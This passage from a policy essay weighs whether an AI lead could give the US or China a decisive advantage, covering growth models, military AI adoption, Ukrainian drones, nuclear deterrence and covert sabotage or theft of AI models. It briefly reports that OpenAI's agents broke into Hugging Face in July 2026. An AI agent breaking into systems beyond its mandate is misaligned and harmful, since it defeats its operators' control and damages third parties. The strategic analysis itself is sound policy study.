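which he rounds down. But a leader that is steadily four times as fast adds the same amount to the logarithmic gap every year. λx stands for something stronger, a gap that grows faster the larger it already is. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A constant speed-up would fit better as a longer head start, which in this model has no effect on whether the lead closes. To justify a positive λx, one needs evidence that the speed-up from AI research compounds, and the evidence at Anthropic and OpenAI does not yet show that.

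Other simplifications could push the results either way. The blocs produce a single good and hardly trade, so the leader never sells the follower AI services that would raise the follower's productivity. Governments don't form alliances or confiscate anything. Followers copy at the same rate however large the gap becomes, even though there is more to copy from a leader who is far ahead. Sytsma notes that if the rate rose with the gap, the lead would be large but limited instead of growing forever.

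Sytsma also assumes that AI can do any job a person can. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, but that extra AI adds less and the feedback through deployment is weaker while people remain important to production. The assumption explains most of the difference between his account and Ding's. If AI can replace people in every task, a country needs data centers more than engineers, and deployment could take a few years. If AI needs skilled people around it, as electricity and computers did, Ding's estimate of decades is more likely to be right. Current systems are somewhere in between and are getting closer to Sytsma's assumption.

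### From wealth to power

Even a very large economic lead does not directly give a country power over a rival. Ding limits his theory to growth, and Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can force others to do anything. A richer country can buy more weapons, pay more allies and shut a rival out of more markets, but its lead has little effect on the rival until it does so. Sytsma's gaps are also per person, so a hundredfold lead over a country with four times the population would be a 25-fold lead in total income. That would still be overwhelming, but a 30 percent lead per person over China would leave the United States with the smaller economy.

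A lead in deployment is harder for a rival to cancel than a lead from reaching a capability threshold first. A Chinese firm can train on an American model's answers in a few weeks, but it can't copy thousands of hospitals and factories that have learned to work with AI. If nothing adds to a deployment gap, Sytsma's ranges imply that it halves every two to eight years. The rival may also use that time to deploy its own slightly worse but much cheaper models, since a country doesn't need the best model for most office work.

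A lead is harder to cancel once it reinforces itself. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits to act until the leader has five times the follower's income. A strong denial policy, which slows the leader's research and data center construction, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Restricting where the leader could sell its AI prevented the gap in 19 percent and 1 percent of cases, respectively. Acting earlier helped in most versions. These results assume that a country with a fifth of its rival's income can impose such policies, which the model does not test.

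Both sides can see far more of each other's deployment than of the research inside a laboratory, because data centers are large, companies advertise their customers, and governments publish surveys. But nobody can see the point that matters. No statistics office measures β or ρ, and a lead that will grow for decades looks the same at first as one that will disappear. In 1987 Solow could see computers everywhere, but he could not tell from the productivity figures which country would gain most from them.

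Whether further gains eventually matter less depends on which account is right. In Ding's, they do. When nearly every firm in both countries has electricity, having had it first is no great advantage, although the early user may keep the industries and income it gained. In Sytsma's diverging runs, each gain makes the next one larger, and the lead has no natural end. Neither account contains a level of adoption, such as 25 or 70 percent, at which a country has won. The nearest thing to a decisive milestone is the moment when the forces that widen a lead overtake those that close it, and the number of users does not by itself determine whether a country reaches that moment.

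## Integration into military and state functions

A richer economy gives a government more to spend, but the government gains power over a rival only when its armed forces, intelligence agencies or officials can use AI. Integration is the milestone at which AI has changed the decisions a state makes, how it carries them out, and the results. Having a chatbot account or a contract with an AI company does not meet this definition.

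### Accounts and results

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026), about two-thirds of the three million personnel it serves. The figure doesn't distinguish between people planning an air campaign and people rewording emails.

Figures for time saved come closer to measuring results. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours, compared with 200 hours for staff (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. Saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 150 people. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an army captain describes an AI agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Both were promoting the tools, and hours saved don't show whether the work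 was as good.

Military uses of AI include finding targets, moving supplies, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. State uses include intelligence analysis, administration and surveillance. Faster administration does not by itself affect a rival, and surveillance gives a government power mainly over its own population, though it also hinders foreign spies. Intelligence analysis can serve military or other state purposes. The Pentagon's Maven system, which dates from 2017, identifies objects in images and video, and an analyst might use its output to brief a diplomat or to choose a target.

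### The navy that invented the aircraft carrier

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money and organizational capital it requires. Organizational capital, in his adoption-capacity theory, is the ability to change recruiting, training and operations. When an innovation is cheap and fits existing routines, many states adopt it quickly and the inventor's advantage is short-lived. When it is expensive, poorer states look for an alternative, such as an ally. When it disrupts careers and doctrine, even rich states may fail to absorb it, and those that succeed keep their advantage longer.

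For example, Britain completed HMS Argus, the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, in September 1918, three and a half years before the US Navy commissioned its first carrier in March 1922. But the Royal Air Force controlled the British navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and British admirals mainly wanted carriers to support their battleships. The US Navy gave aviation its own bureau, put aviators in command of carriers, and practised massed air strikes in its exercises.

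Japan also learned to use carriers together. In November 1940, Britain attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto with 21 aircraft from one carrier. Thirteen months later, Japan sent about 350 aircraft from six carriers against Pearl Harbor. Britain had invented the carrier, but the American and Japanese navies made better use of it, partly because Britain was poorer than the United States and expected to fight closer to land bases.

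The theory is harder to use for forecasting, because organizational capital is hard to measure. Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age to gauge its rigidity when he explains which groups took up suicide bombing. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF think a group's size is a better guide. Neither measure distinguishes the American and Chinese armed forces, which are both old and very large.

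The theory is more helpful for comparing uses of AI. These ratings are rough judgements:

| Use | Money needed once a model exists | Organizational change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws and writing attacks | Moderate, mostly for computing | Small, since existing hackers get a better tool |
| Guiding a small drone to its target | As little as $50 to $100 a drone | Moderate, in training and supply |
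| Running a campaign with AI support | High, for sensors, networks and secure computing | Large, in command, doctrine and careers |

### Why absorption takes years

Let a be the absorption time, the years or months a state needs to turn an available model into changed results. Then

L(integration) = L(model) + a(follower) − a(leader)

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China in AI models, and both militaries need three years to integrate a new model. The United States then leads in integration by seven months too. If China needs only two years, it leads in integration by five months.

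The Cipher Brief argues that an American lead of a few months in models is "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. By the formula, slow absorption cancels a lead only if the leader takes longer than its rival to absorb AI and the difference exceeds the lead. When both sides take years, a difference of seven months would not be surprising.

Procurement causes some of the delay. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) ordered the Pentagon to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. (The administration has renamed the Defense Department the Department of War.) *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials had promised ChatGPT and Grok in December 2025 but added them to the portal only on 31 August 2026, for unclassified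 work. The delay of almost nine months matched the highest common estimates of the American lead over China, though personnel could use Google's Gemini in the meantime. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes months of it to security testing. Program managers must also reconcile the 30-day rule with binding requirements in the 2026 defense act, a problem Courtney examines in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*.

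The Pentagon can also lose access to a leading model for political reasons. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks. It refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the government had acted illegally, but for about six months the company's lead in models had been of little use to the American military.

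Data and computing cause further delays. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* quotes the deputy secretary complaining that outdated classification procedures trap "vital data in stovepipes". The Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Its contract with OpenAI gives access to models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so troops can't build them into weapons or use them after an enemy cuts the connection. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says a model is useless in the field if it can't run on the hardware there.

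Military AI can take years to produce results even after the software works. The Defense Logistics Agency wants AI to predict which parts units will need. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the agency's chief information officer says some weapon parts take between two and five years to buy, make and deliver. Even a perfect forecast made in 2026 would not change deliveries of those parts until 2028 at the earliest.

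A review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, suggests that testing and training remain weak. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports 378 Pentagon AI uses. GAO surveyed officials on ten projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts.

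Hegseth argues in his memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Less testing would get systems to units sooner, but units might take longer to absorb them, because a commander who has seen a system pick the wrong target may stop using it. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that service members must understand a system's limits well enough to know when not to defer to it.

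The army's promotion rules also discourage the people it needs. Dotterrer describes a program that trains experienced officers in machine learning for four years. They return too late to complete the assignments that promotion boards expect, and do worse in promotion than other officers. The US Navy solved a similar problem with carriers by making aviators eligible for important commands.

### What is known about China

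American analysts tend to think China takes less time to absorb AI. Dotterrer cites Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who regards military AI as a contest in adoption. Vaughn thinks China has an advantage because of its policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to move commercial technology quickly into the armed forces. According to The Cipher Brief's summary, the 2026 American intelligence assessment describes a Chinese national strategy to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. The Cipher Brief also reports that China is rapidly deploying autonomous drones and using DeepSeek's models in military healthcare.

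These accounts describe China's institutions and plans better than its results. A government that can direct its technology companies may get a model to its military faster, but it still has to test the model, connect it to sensors and train officers to use it. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found Chinese defense experts worried about data, sensors, networks and the trustworthiness of AI systems. For about a decade, Chinese military publications have also used the term "five incapables" to criticize commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. AI might help such commanders, but they would have trouble recognizing when its advice was bad.

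JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that both armed forces have considerable difficulty using AI at scale, and that AI has not yet produced a decisive, observable shift in the military balance. Neither government has much incentive to disclose its progress or its problems. Outsiders have no Chinese absorption time to put into the formula, so they cannot say which country leads in integration.

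### The nearest match to deliverable nuclear forces

In 1947 the United States had parts for a few bombs and about two dozen aircraft that could carry them. A country with an excellent model that its army can't use is in a similar position. To coerce a rival, a government needs means it can use, and the rival must expect it to use them. Of the candidate milestones, integration is the closest to deliverable parity in this respect, because the others concern only a model, a research process or an economy.

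Dotterrer adds that fielding matters more in AI because inventions spread easily. The physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because governments can keep the materials scarce. AI methods spread through publications and open-weight models within months. If both sides soon have similar models, the difference in what they can do comes from computing power, skilled people and the speed of their organizations. Hegseth's memo calls "cycle time and adoption rates" the "decisive variables" of the period.

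A country capable of assured nuclear retaliation had little need for more weapons, but nobody has identified an equivalent threshold for military AI. JPMorganChase expects gains in intelligence, supply and decision-making to accumulate gradually. An army that finds targets 20 percent faster each year may eventually win battles it would once have lost, but no single year's improvement decides who leads.

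### Cyber operations within weeks

Absorption may matter much less in cyber operations. A state's hackers already have targets, computers and authority to act, and they can put a new model into their existing tools. If a is close to zero for both sides, the lead in integration equals the lead in models. The gap of months between American and Chinese models would then give the leading side a usable advantage of the same length.

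An incident in July 2026 shows how quickly a new model can be put to use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the clean-up required a capable model with relaxed safety limits. Alina Polyakova, who heads the Washington think tank CEPA, writes that China's GLM-5.2 was the model that worked. It had attracted wide attention only in June. The users were defending a company rather than attacking a state, but they didn't need new doctrine or a long procurement process to adopt the model.

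Military cyber operations often take longer. A commander who wants an air-defense network to fail at the hour of an air strike needs access that may take hackers months to obtain, and some confidence that the attack will work. A new model helps with parts of that preparation. It could almost immediately make it easier to steal from or disrupt weakly defended targets, but those attacks are less likely to decide a conflict.

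Horowitz's theory also implies that if the leader can absorb a cyber model in weeks, the follower can probably do the same once it has one. A lead in models therefore matters soonest in cyber, but the advantage may also disappear soonest there.

### Ukraine without a frontier model

Ukraine builds none of the world's leading AI models, yet Polyakova calls it the fastest adopter of AI on the battlefield. She writes that AI-enabled drones have raised Ukraine's strike success "from as low as 20% to as high as 80%". She gives no source, but the figures closely match those in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote the study, and Breaking Defense (2025) covered its publication that March.

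Bondar's figures are 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. She describes this as a three- or fourfold improvement, which is right if the starting point is 20 percent, but from 10 percent it would be seven- or eightfold. The study draws on dozens of interviews rather than a controlled trial. The interviewees were Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have products to sell.

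The improvement also applies to a narrow task. A human pilot flies the drone to the area and picks the target. The software then guides the final approach, so the drone can continue when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Success means landing within a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armor is weakest.

Much of the gain comes from the software replacing pilots' skill. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so the software would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. Novices gain much more, and they can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less.

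CSIS also reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. If half a percent of drones succeed 75 percent of the time and the rest succeed 15 percent of the time, the average success rate for the whole force rises from 15 to 15.3 percent. Ukraine had shown that the technology could work, but in 2024 it had barely begun to integrate it.

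Other sources from the period are less favorable to AI drones. National Security Journal reports that both Russia and Ukraine had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones controlled through fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. It also quotes the objection that three standard drones are better than one with onboard AI. If each standard drone has a 15 percent chance of hitting its target, three have a 39 percent chance of at least one hit, well below the 75 percent chance for one AI drone. If a skilled pilot raises each standard drone's chance to 40 percent, three have a 78 percent chance, about the same as one AI drone.

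That calculation treats the three attempts as independent, but a jammer that stops one standard drone will probably stop all three. The cost comparison may also be out of date. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100. Adding a $100 module would make one AI drone cost as much as three standard ones only if a standard drone cost $50, and most cost several hundred dollars.

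AI guidance for the final approach seems to have spread since then. Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter, describes its adoption as widespread. CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* credits large numbers of precise drones with much of Ukraine's progress in 2026, after a year of Russian gains. Production, tactics and experience contributed to that progress along with AI guidance, so the battlefield results can't confirm the 80 percent figure.

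Ukraine shows that a country can lead in an important military use of AI without a frontier model. Its engineers retrain small, freely available models on data from the front and run them on cheap chips. They learn within days whether a change works, and the army desperately needs what they build. A peacetime army has neither that quick feedback nor that urgent need, so Ukraine's speed is a poor guide to how quickly the United States or China could adopt the same technology.

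Russia has not been far behind Ukraine in developing drones that guide themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Ukrainian forces demonstrated machine-vision drones in March 2024, and that Russian developers presented the Tyuvik, a drone with automatic homing, in June. The developers announced serial production 11 months later. In July 2025, the Institute found that Russian drones, however they were guided, were seriously disrupting Ukrainian supplies near Pokrovsk.

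### What a rival can see before a war

Integration best meets the first test for a decisive milestone because it directly changes what a state can do to its rival. Ukraine's drones can hit targets that jamming would once have protected. But even this advantage has not let Ukraine dictate terms to Russia. In most other fields, the published gains are in doing existing work faster.

A rival can cancel the advantage more easily in some uses than in others. In Ukraine, jamming, fiber-optic cable and rival drones all appeared within months. A well-trained command system would be harder to match, since the rival would need years of its own exercises and reforms. Further gains would still matter, unless AI someday crossed a different kind of threshold by letting one side threaten the other's nuclear forces.

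The main weakness of military integration as a milestone is that it is hard to observe. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but an AI drone may differ from an ordinary one only by a small circuit board, and a software update to a command system leaves nothing to photograph. Both governments also keep their most important uses secret. A state could be well ahead without its rival knowing, in which case its lead would not deter that rival.

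Even a state's own peacetime figures may mislead it. Skydio, an American manufacturer, designed its X2 drone to meet US military requirements that dated from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. In Ukraine, the drone could not change frequencies to escape Russian jamming and often lost contact with its operators. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement. The United States and China have not tested their AI systems against each other in combat.

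## The trailing side's power to cancel an advantage

The Soviet Union, the follower, brought about deliverable parity. Once Soviet forces could survive an attack and retaliate, nothing the United States built afterwards restored its freedom to attack. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* puts Soviet parity roughly four years after the first American bomb, but that is the date of the first Soviet test, well over a decade before deliverable parity.

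An offset is anything that lets the trailing side cancel the leader's advantage without matching its technology. The Soviet army was an offset in the 1940s because it could threaten Western Europe while the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb. In an AI race, the trailing side might rely on a nuclear force, sabotage the leader's AI projects, steal its models, or defend itself with weaker AI. Theft is a borderline case because it gives the trailing side the leader's technology, even though that side couldn't develop it.

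### Nuclear weapons against better AI

A country without a good AI model can still launch a missile. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if nuclear deterrence survives artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. The paper also reports the opposing view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*.

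Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear states depends less on which side is stronger than on the "balance of nerves". This balance favors the side that cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares about enough.

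The protection covers only those vital matters, because a threat to start a nuclear war over lost exports or a hacked ministry is hard to believe. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the possibility of "salami-slicing", in which the leader weakens the follower in steps each too small to justify retaliation. The follower can try to prevent this by announcing which step it will not tolerate, but the leader may doubt the threat until it is tested.

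### Finding, silencing and intercepting the force

AI might also destroy the follower's ability to retaliate. Assured retaliation depended on N × s × p, the number of weapons that would survive a first strike and get through. An attack on the follower's command system adds another term, the share c of surviving weapons whose crews can still receive and carry out an order to fire. The condition becomes

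N × s × c × p ≥ D

where D is still the number needed to destroy the attacker. Finding submarines and mobile launchers lowers s, disrupting command lowers c, and missile defense lowers p. In the earlier example, 100 of a country's 1,000 weapons arrived. Halving s, c and p leaves 12 or 13.

Whether 12 are enough to deter an attack is a political judgement, and the deterrence theorists and Kroenig would disagree about it. Winter-Levy notes that most academics side with the theorists, while American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

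Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for low-frequency sound in a noisy ocean. To find them, AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up a submarine's wake on the surface. The trailing side can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in home waters and guard them with its own sensors. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, but it was never able to destroy the entire Soviet force.

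Mobile launchers look more exposed, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI could analyze the rest. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures to train a model on. AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search and then bombard. Countermeasures include netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI.

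An attacker would also have to find everything at nearly the same moment, because a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has eight submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, its chance of destroying all 108 is only 34 percent (0.99^108). To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9 percent chance against each target. In practice the chances would be linked, since a decoy that fools the attacker's sensors once may fool them everywhere.

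Winter-Levy considers cyber attack on command systems the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, and the hardest to assess. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American network alone, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a government can cut its nuclear command off from outside networks entirely. An attacker can't test its malware on the real network without seeming to start a war. Even complete success might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. But a delay could give the attacker more time to find launchers.

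Missile defense has to stop hundreds of warheads in under 30 minutes. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that missile defenses could not intercept.

AI might also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes an argument by Edward Geist of RAND that AI could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, but also expect an expensive and dangerous arms race. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

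### What software can do and what someone has to build

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, reaches the opposite conclusion, because he thinks the cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. He expects AI to be able to cut the cost of designing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. If only the leader has that AI, its interceptors cost $100,000 while the follower's missiles still cost $1 million. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and enough radar satellites and underwater drones to watch the oceans. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads could also cut deaths from a first strike from millions to tens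 of thousands, which might make a government less reluctant to order one.

Pimpale's own figures give reason to doubt the tenfold saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales take 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of this work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the old total, so a rocket would be two to three times cheaper. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that much of the price of components also pays for intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This argument may hold for instruments made in small numbers, but it is less likely to hold for fuel and metal.

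Decoys can reverse the advantage again. If the follower adds ten decoys at $10,000 each to a $1 million missile, the package costs $1.1 million. A leader that can't tell the decoys from the warhead needs 11 interceptors, which also cost $1.1 million. The leader's best answer would be software that picks out the warhead.

| Part of a disarming attack | What software could improve quickly | What someone has to build |
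|---|---|---|
| Finding mobile launchers | Searching images and signals already collected | Radar satellites that watch continuously |
| Finding submarines | Combining data from existing sensors | Undersea sensors and long-range drones |
| Disrupting command | Finding and using flaws in networks | Weapons against satellites and airborne command posts |
| Intercepting missiles | Predicting flight paths and recognizing decoys | Thousands of interceptors |

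The items in the last column take years and are hard to hide. The United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation until 2028. A rival that sees such a system being deployed has time to build more launchers or quieter submarines.

Those can take even longer, as a thought experiment in an OpenAI paper shows. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the field would advance by a century by 2040. It would then be some fifty years ahead of where planners expect it to be when the last Columbia-class submarine retires, and that submarine would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The tenfold rate is only a supposition, and someone would still have to put the new sensors in the sea, but a rival can rewrite its detection software faster than a navy can redesign a submarine.

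Software improvements are also much harder to see. If the leader suddenly becomes able to pick out every launcher in its existing satellite images, the follower may not know that anything has changed.

### Sabotage before the lead matters

A follower that doubts its nuclear force will still deter the leader might try to stop the leader from developing the dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that bids for dominance through superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could start covertly, such as by corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centers. They don't need AI as good as their target's to do this. Since every state knows it could be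 attacked this way, none should make the bid.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat of sabotage requires a clear red line that both sides can monitor, and the state making the threat must be able and willing to act on it. Security at the AI projects must also fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to see progress and sabotage it.

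The red line may be the weakest part. Even with Anthropic's internal data, Anthropic and METR had trouble deciding when the company's research had doubled in speed, so a foreign intelligence agency would find it much harder. A line based on the size of a training run would be easier to monitor, but it would miss a laboratory that got better results from the chips it already had.

The follower may also have to keep attacking. If the leader is 12 months ahead and each successful attack delays it by two months, the follower needs six successes to draw level, or about 12 attempts if half of them fail. The leader will improve its security after each attempt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over racing, warns that frontier projects might become very resistant to covert sabotage and cyber attack. A missile strike would then be the only remaining threat, a situation the paper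 considers dangerously unstable. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only before the leader has trained the AI that gives it its advantage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the temptation to sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and that governments can only make the situation more or less stable. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive attack.

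MAIM also depends partly on nuclear deterrence. A follower that bombs a data center risks retaliation from the leader. If the follower has a nuclear force that could survive an attack, the leader has reason to limit that retaliation. Without such a force, the follower's threat to go beyond covert sabotage is much less believable.

### Stolen weights

Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of model weights among the covert options. Unlike other sabotage, theft leaves the leader's model intact and gives the follower a copy that the leader can't recall. It also goes further than learning from the leader's public answers, since a thief can take a model that the leader has never released.

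A follower that steals the leader's model trails on that model only by the time between its completion and the theft. If the leader finished the model in January and the follower copied it in March, the follower is two months behind, even if it would have needed a year to build its own. But the follower still needs chips to run it. If American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a Chinese laboratory could run about a sixteenth as many copies. That may be enough to find flaws in China's own power grid but far too few to automate research at the leader's pace.

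The stolen files also don't contain everything the follower needs to train the next model. The follower would have to reconstruct the training data and methods, perhaps with the stolen model's help, or steal again. Theft is an unreliable offset because one successful security improvement by the leader can end it just when the follower needs it most. The same improvement would make sabotage harder, so the follower could lose both offsets at once.

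### Defense with adequate AI

A defender can often get by with weaker AI than the attacker has. Netting and decoys work against very good image recognition if the launcher is fully out of sight. In cyber defense, a country can use last year's model to repair many flaws, and it can disconnect its most important systems.

This offset can fail because an attacker may need only one flaw the defender missed. If a network had 100 flaws similar to CAISI's hacking challenges, a defender using DeepSeek V4 Pro would find about 32. An attacker using GPT-5.5 would find about 71, including at least 39 that the defender had not repaired. Disconnecting the network would help more than repairing it in this case, but a bank or a railway can't operate while disconnected.

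In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a defensive approach for the United States, even though it is now ahead. They say it should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. A leader that can't be sure of staying ahead can use such offsets just as a follower can.

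Some protective measures create new dangers. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that lets junior officers fire without orders from the capital has less control over them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that a state afraid of falling behind might move to launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report an attack, before the first explosion. Horowitz (2026) expects states to be less likely to automate their nuclear forces dangerously if they trust their ability to retaliate. An advantage that the leader never uses could therefore still make nuclear war more likely.

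### A one-year lead, with and without nuclear weapons

Suppose one country reaches every AI milestone a year before its rival, whether that means passing a capability threshold, automating its research or equipping its army. But the rival has a nuclear force that the leader cannot reliably destroy.

| The leader demands | Rival with a survivable nuclear force | Rival without one |
|---|---|---|
| Better trade terms | Possible, through economic pressure | Possible, through economic pressure |
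| A disputed island | Depends on who will run the greater risk | Likely, if the leader can win the local battle |
| An end to frontier AI training | Very unlikely | Possible, by threatening to bomb data centers |
| A new government | Very unlikely | Uncertain, because it may require an occupation |

The rival can use its nuclear force to refuse any demand that threatens its territory or its government. The leader can still take the rival's customers, steal its secrets and arm its neighbors. The outcome of a dispute over an island is harder to predict. A year's advantage in drones might win the leader the battle, but the rival could threaten to escalate, and the leader would have to decide how much risk the island was worth.

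Without the nuclear force to deter it, the leader can threaten the rival's data centers at much lower risk. This may be the most important change, because the leader could make a one-year lead last for decades by destroying them. A nuclear force therefore protects the rival's chance to catch up as well as its territory.

Even then, the leader could not necessarily dictate everything. The American atomic monopoly did not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. The United States later failed to impose its preferred governments on Vietnam and Afghanistan, despite far better technology. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, gives the extreme example of North Sentinel Island, whose small population has stone-age tools and has violently resisted every outside attempt at contact. Modern states could easily conquer the island, but they have little reason to and would find conquest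 morally unacceptable. Vietnam and Afghanistan are better evidence, because the United States badly wanted to win.

### When a lead outruns the offsets

The example suggests that an AI lead is decisive only when it outruns the follower's offsets. Three times, all counted in years, make this more exact. T is how long the leader takes to field a new means of attack. V is how long the follower takes, from the same starting date, to notice. R is how much longer it then needs to put a countermeasure in place. The follower is exposed for

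W = V + R − T

years, or not at all if W is zero or less.

If space-based interceptors take six years to build, and the follower notices after one year and needs three more to respond, W is −2 years, so the follower is ready two years before the interceptors are. Software that finds mobile launchers might take only six months to build. If the follower notices after 18 months and needs another six to respond, the follower is exposed for 18 months.

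A one-year lead limits how long such a software advantage can stay secret. The follower will have the same software about a year after the leader and can test it on its own launchers, so V is at most T + L, where L is the lead, and the follower's exposure is at most L + R. The follower can avoid the exposure altogether by covering its roads and building decoys before it has proof it needs them.

A leader can't easily use a secret advantage to make threats. To coerce its rival, it has to reveal what it can do. The rival then starts work on a countermeasure, which gives the leader roughly R years to win concessions. The leader could keep the secret and attack, but it would be risking its cities on a system it had never tested against a real opponent. Pimpale thinks the leverage would still be enormous, because the leader could credibly threaten to win almost any war. That would be true if R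 were long, as it might be for a rival that needs new submarines.

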